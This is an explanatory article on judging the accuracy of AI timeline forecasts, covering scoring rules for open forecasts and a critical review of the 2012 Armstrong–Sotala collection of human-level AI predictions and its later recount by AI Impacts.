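# How prediction age and target date affect the accuracy of AI timeline forecasts

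## What it means for a dated forecast to be right or wrong

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will be able to do something. It may be about a milestone, which is a specific task or test result such as writing a good school essay, or about human-level AI, which could do nearly all the mental work people do. People have made such forecasts since 1950, ranging from a remark that names a year to a set of probabilities covering the rest of the century.

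Governments, companies and safety researchers plan around AI timeline forecasts, but nobody can test a forecast of 2045 today. The nearest substitute is the record of older forecasts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) asked whether the many predictions about AI are reliable. Muehlhauser (2019) had a similar aim in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which he wrote for a grantmaking foundation. He thought new experiments would be ideal, but each would take at least ten years to give a result, so he looked for old forecasts he could check. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them, for reasons that recur below.

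Specialists rank this kind of checking high. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, drew up a research agenda with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then respond again. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 scored a list of research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest for importance, at 4.62, and above average for feasibility, at 3.84. A separate question, how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be, scored 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of all. Only eight or nine people scored each of these questions, so the scores are imprecise, but the gap in feasibility is wide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who count anything beyond five years as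 long-term, attribute the gap to the wait for results and the loose wording of most existing long-term forecasts.

### Forecast date, target date, distance and prediction age

Suppose a researcher predicted in 2010 that a computer program would produce a good school essay by 2025. The forecast date is 2010 and the target date is 2025. The distance is the 15 years between them, which never changes. The prediction age is the number of years from the forecast date to the day of scoring, so it grows from 5 in 2015 to 16 in 2026. The forecast is open until events settle whether it was right, and resolved after that. The date shift is the number of years the predicted date moves per calendar year between forecasts. If the researcher made a new forecast of 2035 in 2020, the date shift would be 1, because the predicted date moved ten years in ten calendar years. If the researcher still predicted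 2025, it would be 0.

The forecaster's age, here the researcher's age in 2010, is a separate matter. It has been studied separately because of the Maes–Garreau law, a conjecture that people tend to place welcome technologies at the latest date they can still hope to live to see. If so, older forecasters should predict earlier dates. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and their predicted time to AI, in predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That is close to no correlation, although another effect could be masking a relationship.

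### When events can settle a forecast

Every forecast of an election result can be scored the day after the vote, but AI milestones have no scheduled date. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, distinguish scheduled events from unscheduled ones, such as wars, volcanic eruptions and technological breakthroughs. They point out that a forecast of an unscheduled event can be judged only when the event happens or the forecast's deadline passes.

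That rule has lopsided consequences. Take four forecasts of a single event that has not happened by October 2026. (For anyone who thinks that human-level AI has yet to arrive, it can serve as the event.)

| Forecast date | Target date | Distance | Prediction age in 2026 | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1980 | 10 years | 56 years | Wrong: too early |
| 1990 | 2030 | 40 years | 36 years | Open |
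| 2010 | 2025 | 15 years | 16 years | Wrong: too early |
| 2020 | 2060 | 40 years | 6 years | Open |

Two forecasts have failed and none has succeeded. Until the event happens, a forecast that it will happen can fail, when its target date passes, but cannot succeed. The table doesn't show whether the forecasts made in 1990 and 2020 are good or bad.

Now let the event arrive in 2029. If the forecasters named the year in which they expected it, the 1990 forecast turns out one year too late and the 2020 forecast 31 years too late. Before its target date, a forecast can show no other kind of error, since a predicted date proves too early only by passing. If the forecasters meant "by 2030" and "by 2060", however, an event in 2029 makes both of them right. Old predictions often leave it unclear whether the year was a best guess or a deadline, and the checker then has to choose. (Forecasts that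 something will *not* happen work in reverse. A claim in 1970 that the event would not come before 2000 proved correct in 2000.)

Older forecasts fail more often even if forecasters never get better or worse. Suppose that every year a new group of forecasters spreads its predicted dates evenly over the next 50 years, and that no group knows more than any other. As long as the event does not happen, a tenth of each group's dates will have failed after 5 years, half after 25 and all of them after 50. In 2026, all of the 1976 group's dates would have failed, along with half of the 2001 group's and a tenth of the 2021 group's. The later groups would look more accurate only because fewer of their dates had passed. The failed predictions are also unrepresentative of predictions as a whole because, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes, they are disproportionately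 early predictions of dates that were close at the time.

When a collection covers many different events, some of which have happened, selection has the opposite effect. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would occur by its target date. At nine of the ten successive moments examined, all but the last, the events in the resolved forecasts had happened more often than the forecaster's probabilities implied. This is because a forecast can resolve "yes" before its target date but can't resolve "no" until that date.

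Lehmann found this effect in real data, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Only 35 of the questions had target dates after August 2024, when he collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. His remedy is to exclude every forecast whose target date has not yet passed, even if the event has already occurred. Anyone who checks AI forecasts by counting the milestones that arrived before their predicted dates, and sets aside those still pending, will conclude that forecasters were too cautious whether or not they were.

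### Single dates, ranges and probabilities

How fully a forecast can be scored depends on what the forecaster wrote down. At minimum, a forecaster gives a single date, without saying how confident they are. Confidence matters because, as Muehlhauser explains, having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for someone who was 50% confident in each but a bad one for someone who was 90% confident. A checker can read a lone date as the year by which the forecaster thought the event was as likely as not to happen, but that is the checker's assumption.

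A forecast that gives a range of dates has more room to be right, but it isn't necessarily more informative. Muehlhauser cites one from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." The dates are clear, but nobody can say how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable, or how sure the forecasters were of the range. Another forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would qualify. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 doesn't have this problem, because it gives a specific level that can be measured.

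Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for probabilities in one of two ways, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used both. Some respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until they would expect human-level AI with each probability. Others saw fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability of human-level AI by each. The two sets of answers ought to describe the same beliefs, but respondents who saw fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter. Wording alone made that difference, which is a reason for care when two surveys with different questions seem to disagree.

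Either kind of answer gives three points on a curve that rises from 0 towards 100% over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each person's three points to get a probability for every date. This method assumes that the event is certain to happen eventually, which some respondents may not have believed.

Probabilities also change what counts as a wrong forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of being reached by the end of 2025, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. If it has not been reached by 2026, she was not wrong, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance. Measuring how well she has done so far requires a score.

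### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

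Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80% and says 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, the lowest and therefore best they can expect. Saying 90% would raise the expected score to 0.17, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if honesty gives the best expected score. Simpler rules can lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule under which forecasters earn whatever probability they gave to the actual outcome. When asked whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster earns more on average by saying 5% (0.80) than by saying the correct 17% (0.72).

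Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen, the forecaster is well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster who gave 100% to those seven events and 0% to the other three would be equally well calibrated but would have a perfect score of 0. Calibration therefore does not measure how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from events that won't. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin flips by always saying 50%.

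He also warns that Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are. People who forecast the weather may score better than people who forecast new social movements simply because weather is easier to forecast. The same caution applies to comparing forecasts at short and long distances, unless the questions at both distances are equally hard.

Calibration is also hard to measure for forecasts of human-level AI because its arrival is a single event. If a thousand people each gave it a 70% chance of arriving by 2025, it either arrived by then or did not, so the observed frequency is either 0 or 100%. Measuring calibration requires many separate events, which milestones can provide.

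### Scoring a forecast that is still open

The partial score instead uses the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for someone who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Confident errors therefore lower the score sharply. By Metaculus's figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

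Medical researchers have long had to deal with unfinished outcomes, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. Statisticians call a case right-censored when they know only that the event had not happened up to a certain time (Yanagisawa, 2023, *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*). The outcome of an open AI forecast is censored in the same way. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for scoring such forecasts. It cuts the forecast off on the day observations stop, groups all later dates into a single outcome, "later", and scores the result in the ordinary way. If the event has not happened by that day, c, and the forecaster gave a probability F(c) that it would, the log score is ln(1 − F(c)).

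Suppose again that the event had not happened by the end of 2025. A forecaster who gave it a 50% chance of happening by then had assigned 0.5 to it not happening, and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. One who gave it 10% had assigned 0.9 to it not happening, and scores ln 0.9 = −0.11. Both forecasts are still open, but the second has done better so far. Metaculus applies the same idea to date questions that cover a limited range of years. If the event happens after the last date in the range, the forecaster's score depends on the probability they placed beyond that date.

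Rankings made before the event can change once it happens. Someone who said "never" put all their probability on "not yet", so their log score is a perfect 0 until the event happens, when it becomes minus infinity. Rankings of less extreme forecasts can also reverse. Suppose the event happens in 2027, and the forecaster who said 50% by 2025 had put 8% on 2027, while the one who said 10% had put 2% on it. Their final scores are −2.53 and −3.91, so the forecaster who said 50% now ranks higher. Jonkers and colleagues state that scoring a cut-off forecast tests only the part before the cut-off, so with a 2025 cut-off, two people who agree up to that year but differ widely about the 2040s get the same score.

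The method also requires the probability the forecaster had assigned up to the cut-off, and many forecasts give only a total for the whole period. Lehmann's example is a 2008 US Geological Survey forecast of Californian earthquakes over the next 30 years. It put the chance of a large earthquake in one area below 10%, and one struck there in 2019. Judging the forecast before 2038 requires an assumption about how the risk was spread over the years. If it was spread evenly, a 10% chance over 30 years comes to about 4% over the first 11. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year from the start.

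Year-by-year probabilities also reduce the problem of near misses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of forecasters who are asked whether an event will happen by 7 July, when it actually happens on 14 July. Someone who gave it a 90% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this by adding up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, so a week's delay adds only a week's worth of error. It can also score forecasts that are still open, by adding up only the deadlines that have passed. Suppose one forecaster's probability rose steadily from 0 in 2015 to 50% in 2025, and another's rose from 0 to 10%. If the event had not happened by the end of that decade, their running totals would be 0.83 and 0.03.

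Hoga and Lehmann prove that, even under a proper score, forecasters who prefer sooner rewards do best by overstating the chance that an event will come early, because an early event brings an early reward. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 50% chance of happening before its deadline, including a 20% chance of happening early, and values an early reward 1.5 times as much as a late one. Under the Brier score, that person's best answer is about 55%. Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence of such behaviour in Metaculus data, and they infer that existing forecasts of unscheduled events probably lean early. Metaculus does guard against a related strategy. A question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve as "yes" on any day but as "no" only in 2030, so a forecaster might start near 100% and come down later. Metaculus therefore averages scores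 over the whole planned life of the question, entering zeros for the days after an early "yes". This keeps the weight of each day constant, but forecasters may still prefer early rewards.

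## The 2012 collection of 95 predictions of human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Anything that narrows what people should expect of the future counted as a prediction, so the 257 include arguments that AI is impossible and claims about its effect on employment. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

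By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed because their dates had passed, and the other 80 were still open. None had come true, so the collection couldn't show whether short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Armstrong and Sotala instead examined how closely the predictions agreed with one another and whether the failed ones differed from the rest.

### From a statement to a single year

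Few of the 95 forecasters gave both a year and how likely they thought it was. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down to a whole year. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year. For a survey or other set of expert opinions, he used the median expert's date. He did not adjust the dates of forecasters who predicted only partial or superhuman AI, because the list had few predictions of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

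These rules are reasonable, but the midpoint rule can change the meaning of a forecast. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares a prediction of AI "in about 100 years" with one of AI "within about 100 years". If both are made in 2010, the first is recorded as 2110 and the second as 2060, the midpoint of the range from 2010 to 2110. The dates are 50 years apart, though the two forecasters probably meant much the same thing. If human-level AI arrived in 2100, the person who said "within" would have been right, but their recorded date would be 40 years too early.

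The rule matters most for phrases that name shorter periods. It converts "within 40 years" to a distance of 20 years, and anything from "within 32 years" to "within 50 years" to a distance of 16 to 25 years, the range where Armstrong and Sotala later found a cluster. Armstrong read extracts from the original papers to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline. The totals don't show how many of the clustered dates depend on those decisions.

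Reducing a survey to its median answer also discards information. Muehlhauser (2016) reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of the respondents, 27% said in 20 years or less, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. The median answer is between 20 and 50 years. A list of single dates would count the whole survey as one prediction and leave out the 42% who expected to wait until after 2022.

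### Early predictions and their outcomes

The earliest prediction that Armstrong and Sotala discuss is Alan Turing's. Turing (1950) imagined a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He thought they would need to store about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he used as an example. His claim was narrower than a prediction of human-level AI, since a program might get through five minutes of conversation without being able to do most human mental work. If it is treated as a prediction of human-level AI, its date of 2000 was too early.

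In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good (1962) described a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, which people would educate and then ask to design a better machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. He gave no margin of error for the date, but added that his expectations might be wrong.

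Muehlhauser found three more forecasts by Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the twentieth century. In 1970 he expected it in 1994, give or take ten years. His date for much the same event had moved 16 years in the eight years from 1962 to 1970, a date shift of 2.

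One early prediction rests on a disputed quotation. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Other researchers told Darrach that this was optimistic, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". Minsky denied the quotation when the article came out and later called it made up. Muehlhauser is inclined to doubt Darrach, who misspelled the robot's name (Shakey), called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months, although according to one historian it could barely manage a straight corridor.

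Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing that range dates from 1981, so it may not be what he thought in 1970. (The midpoint rule would turn it into a prediction of 202 years.)

| Forecast date | Forecaster | Event | Target date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
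| 1950 | Turing | Success in a five-minute imitation game | About 2000 | 50 years |
| 1959 | Good | Useful artificial brain | 1979 (range 1972–1989) | 20 years |
| 1962 | Good | Machines that transform science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | 35 years |
| 1970 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (range 1984–2004) | 24 years |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Darrach | Average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | 3–8 years |
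| 1970 | Other researchers, according to Darrach | Average human intelligence | About 1985 | 15 years |

Every target date in the table passed without human-level AI, but the early predictions were not all as rash as their reputation suggests. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser isn't sure that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. In the 1972 survey, more respondents chose "more than 50 years" than either of the shorter periods. People who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish a date.

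Who was included in the collection also matters for the later predictions. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version containing 65 predictions and found that 46 came from three sources. AI scientists writing before 1971 supplied 5, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s supplied 18, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012 supplied 23. Most of the interviews appeared on a website created by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the searchers were drawing on sources close to them. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew more machine-learning researchers might have found rather different dates.

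Only three individual predictions were made from 1971 to 1992. Over a third of the predictions in the edited collection were about a year old when Armstrong and Sotala analyzed them, and only a handful were old enough to be much use in judging the accuracy of such forecast dates.

### How far ahead people placed human-level AI

The 95 dates had a median of 2030 and a mean of 2040, according to AI Impacts, and seven were later than 2100. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala treat these gaps as strong evidence of poor forecasting. If two predicted dates are 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever human-level AI arrives.

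For any group of predicted dates, the average squared error equals the variance of the dates plus the squared gap between their mean and the true date. Armstrong and colleagues give a standard deviation of 26 years for the full set, excluding dates beyond 2100. The root-mean-square error of those predictions will therefore be at least 26 years, no matter when human-level AI arrives. Some of the spread comes from pooling forecasts made over six decades. If every forecaster between 1950 and 2012 had said "twenty years from now", the predicted dates would still have ranged from 1970 to 2032.

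Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whereas an even spread over the next 50 years would have put 20% there. The share was 34% (21 of 62) among predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 39% (13 of 33) among the rest. The "expert" label later turned out to be faulty, so these two percentages don't compare experts with non-experts, but the figure for all 95 predictions is unaffected. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reported the fault, and Sotala (2016) acknowledged it in a post of the same title.

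Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster of "expert" predictions at around twenty years weak evidence that forecasters prefer that distance. They mention the common explanation that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but won't be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. The distances fit this explanation, but they would also fit a sincere belief that the problem needed another two decades of work.

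They then looked at the 15 failed predictions, most of which dated from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field that they place in the 1980s and 1990s. They found an "uncanny similarity" between the graph of these predictions' distances and the graphs for the "expert" predictions and the others. They inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same biases and errors as the old ones. People with much better information than their predecessors would be unlikely to arrive at the same spread of distances, so the similarity suggests that forecasters were still choosing dates in much the same way.

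The comparison rests on only 15 cases and may be affected by the selection problem described earlier. Even if the similarity is real, it is evidence about how forecasters choose dates, and a poor method can still produce a correct date. If human-level AI comes in 2032, a forecast of "twenty years" made in 2012 will be exactly right, while the same forecast made in 1960 will have been 52 years too early. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that anyone using an AI timeline prediction should treat it as far more uncertain, which seems the most such a collection can support. They do not argue that human-level AI will come later than people expect.

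### Forecasters' lifespans and the Maes–Garreau law

The Maes–Garreau law offers a different explanation of why people choose the dates they do. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed it in his 2007 essay *The Maes-Garreau Point*, which starts from an observation by the MIT researcher Pattie Maes about her colleagues. In the best-known version, forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes because they hope human-level AI might save them from death. Kelly suggests that people also find it hard to picture the world after they die, so the future they can picture tends to fall within their own lives. He acknowledged that he had not looked at many other predictions to confirm the law.

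Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They calculated the gap between each predicted date and the forecaster's expected year of death. Someone expected to die in 2040 who predicted human-level AI for 2060 would have a gap of +20 years. Someone who followed the law exactly would have a gap of zero. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) had gaps within five years of zero.

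That is too few to support a law, but it doesn't rule out a mild tendency, because Armstrong and Sotala don't estimate how many predictions would have fallen in that 11-year window by chance.

AI Impacts used its edited version of this collection to calculate a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and the distances to their predicted dates. If everyone expected to live to 80 and followed the law exactly, a 30-year-old would predict human-level AI in 50 years, a 60-year-old would predict it in 20, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation implies that age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in distance. The two tests draw on largely the same predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

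### Why experts may have little skill at this task

Armstrong and Sotala had expected to find poor forecasts, because psychologists had already studied which kinds of task allow experts to become good judges. According to a later paper by Armstrong and colleagues, the main finding of that research is that performance depends mostly on the nature of the task. Their list of contrasts, given below in slightly plainer words, comes from the psychologist James Shanteau.

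| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | What they are judging changes |
| They make decisions about things | They make decisions about behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
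| The task recurs | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot break the problem into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Some rows are hard to apply. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a forecast of human-level AI is a judgement about a thing or about behaviour. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala find clearly in the forecasters' favour is that people expect and allow errors.

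Armstrong and Sotala regard the lack of feedback as the most serious problem with AI timeline forecasts. Experts do best when they learn immediately whether they were right, and their performance drops steeply when the answer comes late or never. Distant target dates make this worse. A researcher who predicts human-level AI in 20 years must wait 20 years to learn that the date was too early, and may have retired by then. Few people could make enough such forecasts in a lifetime to learn from their mistakes.

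Disagreement among experts also makes their predictions less credible. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions can't come from the training, and others should discount them. This argument is somewhat too strong, since the average of a divided group may still be informative, but it does undermine the practice of adopting one eminent researcher's date.

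How well people can predict human-level AI depends partly on what it requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress from steady work and money, from "insight", which takes new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out later than promised but seldom absurdly so, even though making one takes a good deal of creative work. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when a famous open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis will be solved. That problem at least has an exact statement, while nobody can even list the insights that human-level AI might need.

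Many forecasters have treated human-level AI as a problem that steady work will solve. They pick a level of computing power, often an estimate of the brain's, and extend the trend in computer hardware until it reaches that level. All three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992 used this method. The trend may be reliable, but the predicted date holds only if computing power is all that researchers lack. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for this assumption.

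Forecasters can improve their accuracy by breaking the problem into parts or by practising on related questions that give quicker answers. They can also write down the criteria they use and turn them into a simple model, which in other fields has often predicted better than the experts who supplied the criteria. Surprisingly many forecasters in the collection did none of this, and some said openly that they were going by feeling. Others, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, predicted intermediate steps as well as the arrival of human-level AI, and people can score the predictions about those steps.

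## What a recount of the same predictions changed

In 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies when human-level AI might arrive, reviewed the collection of statements used in the 2012 paper and reassessed which ones counted as predictions and what date each implied. The median date changed by only a few years. But AI Impacts also found a mistake that invalidated the paper's comparison of experts with non-experts, and a flaw in its argument from failed predictions.

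### From 95 predictions to 65

AI Impacts removed the summary results of large surveys, because a group's median answer is a different kind of evidence from one person's public statement. It also removed duplicates, entries that did not seem to concern general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. It added a few predictions the first searchers had missed. These changes reduced the list from 95 predictions to 65.

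Some of the double counting was hard to spot. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the 1972 survey of computer scientists seems to have entered the collection twice. One entry was listed under Donald Michie, who published the results, and the other under Firschein and Coles, who mentioned the survey in their own paper.

Other entries were genuine predictions that the searchers had collected unevenly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". It also included several 70-year predictions from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but it left out everyone who chose the other two answers. If the question had offered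 "within 40 years" instead, the collection would have recorded 40-year predictions from people with the same beliefs.

### Two dates for each statement

Armstrong had turned each statement into a single date, while AI Impacts looked for two dates implied by each statement. The likely-by date is the earliest year by which human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The unlikely-until date is the latest year at which its existence is still less likely than not.

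The prediction "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 as both the unlikely-until date and the likely-by date. A prediction that there will not be human-level AI in 2050 gives an unlikely-until date of 2050 and no likely-by date. A prediction of "within about 100 years", made in 2010, gives a likely-by date of 2110, whereas Armstrong's midpoint rule gave 2060.

| | Original list, Armstrong's dates | Edited list, Armstrong's dates | Edited list, likely-by dates | Edited list, unlikely-until dates |
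|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

Removing a third of the entries left the median at 2030, so the move to 2033 or 2037 comes entirely from reading the statements differently. The means are of little use because a few extreme dates dominate them. One person in 2012 predicted the year 3012, and a single date like that raises the mean of 65 predictions by about 15 years.

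A weakness of the new reading is that likely-by dates tend to fall later than the dates at which people would put the chance of AI at 50%. For example, a person who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a likely-by date of 3000, though they probably expect it far sooner. Armstrong's midpoints, by contrast, can err in either direction.

The choice of date also affects when a prediction counts as wrong. If someone said in 1960 that AI would come within 50 years, the prediction is wrong after 1985 under the midpoint rule, but stays open until 2010 under the likely-by date. AI Impacts did not repeat the 2012 tests on its edited list, partly because most of them relied on judging by eye whether two graphs looked alike.

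### The labelling error

The 2012 paper reported that 62 expert predictions were similar to 33 non-expert ones, which would suggest that AI researchers had no special knowledge of when human-level AI would come. In 2016, Grace reported that the public spreadsheet behind the paper did not divide people into experts and non-experts.

The dataset did have columns for how each person had reached their date, including causal models, philosophical arguments, restatements of earlier claims and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, and the other 33 did not. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have read this column as a list of experts.

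"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave an opinion without further justification and non-experts who relied on the opinions of experts. The *Life* journalist Brad Darrach was therefore in the "expert" group, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was in the other. Five people, including Kurzweil, I. J. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and none on another.

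The label still had some connection with expertise. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. But she concluded that the label matched expertise too poorly to draw much from the result about experts. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that predictions resting on unexplained expert opinion resembled the rest. This didn't surprise her, because Kurzweil, for example, would give much the same date whether or not he mentioned trends in computer hardware.

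### AGI researchers, other AI researchers and futurists

AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters in another way, separating people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level AI, from other AI researchers. It classed everyone else as "futurists" or "others". Grace describes the sorting as quick and imprecise. A colleague did most of it from his knowledge of the field and some web searches, and he probably already knew some of the predicted dates.

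Armstrong replaced the faulty comparison by counting how many predictions in each of these groups placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead and how many placed it more than 75 years ahead. The table also includes AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median likely-by date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
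| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages fit counts of 7 in 13 for AGI researchers, 6 in 22 for other AI researchers, 7 in 15 for futurists and 1 in 8 for others. If two of the AGI researchers had held different opinions, their group's percentage would have fallen from 54% to 38%.

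The 18-year gap between the medians of AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the best-supported difference, because those are the two largest groups since 2000. According to Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The gap is about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least about sixty years between the least optimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

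Grace considers three explanations for why AGI researchers give earlier dates. They may know more about how close success is. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people generally do. Or the field may attract people who already believed that human-level AI was near, which would make its dates earlier even if everyone were equally well informed.

She tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing how the predictions were distributed. If AGI researchers were underestimating their own projects, their predicted waits might all be shorter than other researchers' by the same fraction. If the field attracted optimists, their dates should resemble the earlier part of the other researchers' range. If they knew more, their dates might fall in a narrower range. All three patterns fitted roughly, so she couldn't tell which explanation was right.

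AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that expert forecasts are probably decades too early because the field attracts optimists. Its main evidence is the gaps between groups' forecasts, which it acknowledges could also result from superior knowledge. It has stronger support for the claim that the overall median depends heavily on whom the searchers happened to include, since AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, far more than their share of the field.

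### Predictions from before and after 2000

AI Impacts found little sign of change over the decades in how far ahead forecasters looked, though such a change might be expected if they were learning from events. The correlation between forecast date and distance was 0.13, so later forecasters looked very slightly further ahead. Forecast date accounts for less than 2% of the variation in distance, and with about 60 predictions, chance alone often produces a correlation of that size.

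AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones. It calculated the share of each group that expected human-level AI within any given number of years. The two shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap it considered fairly likely to arise by chance.

This is weak evidence of similarity because the comparison included only about 18 early predictions and 41 later ones. With so few, a standard test for differences between two distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) would need a gap of about 38 percentage points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, so a substantial change could have gone unnoticed. Most of the predictions were also made within twenty years of one another, so even a perfect match would be little evidence about change over longer periods.

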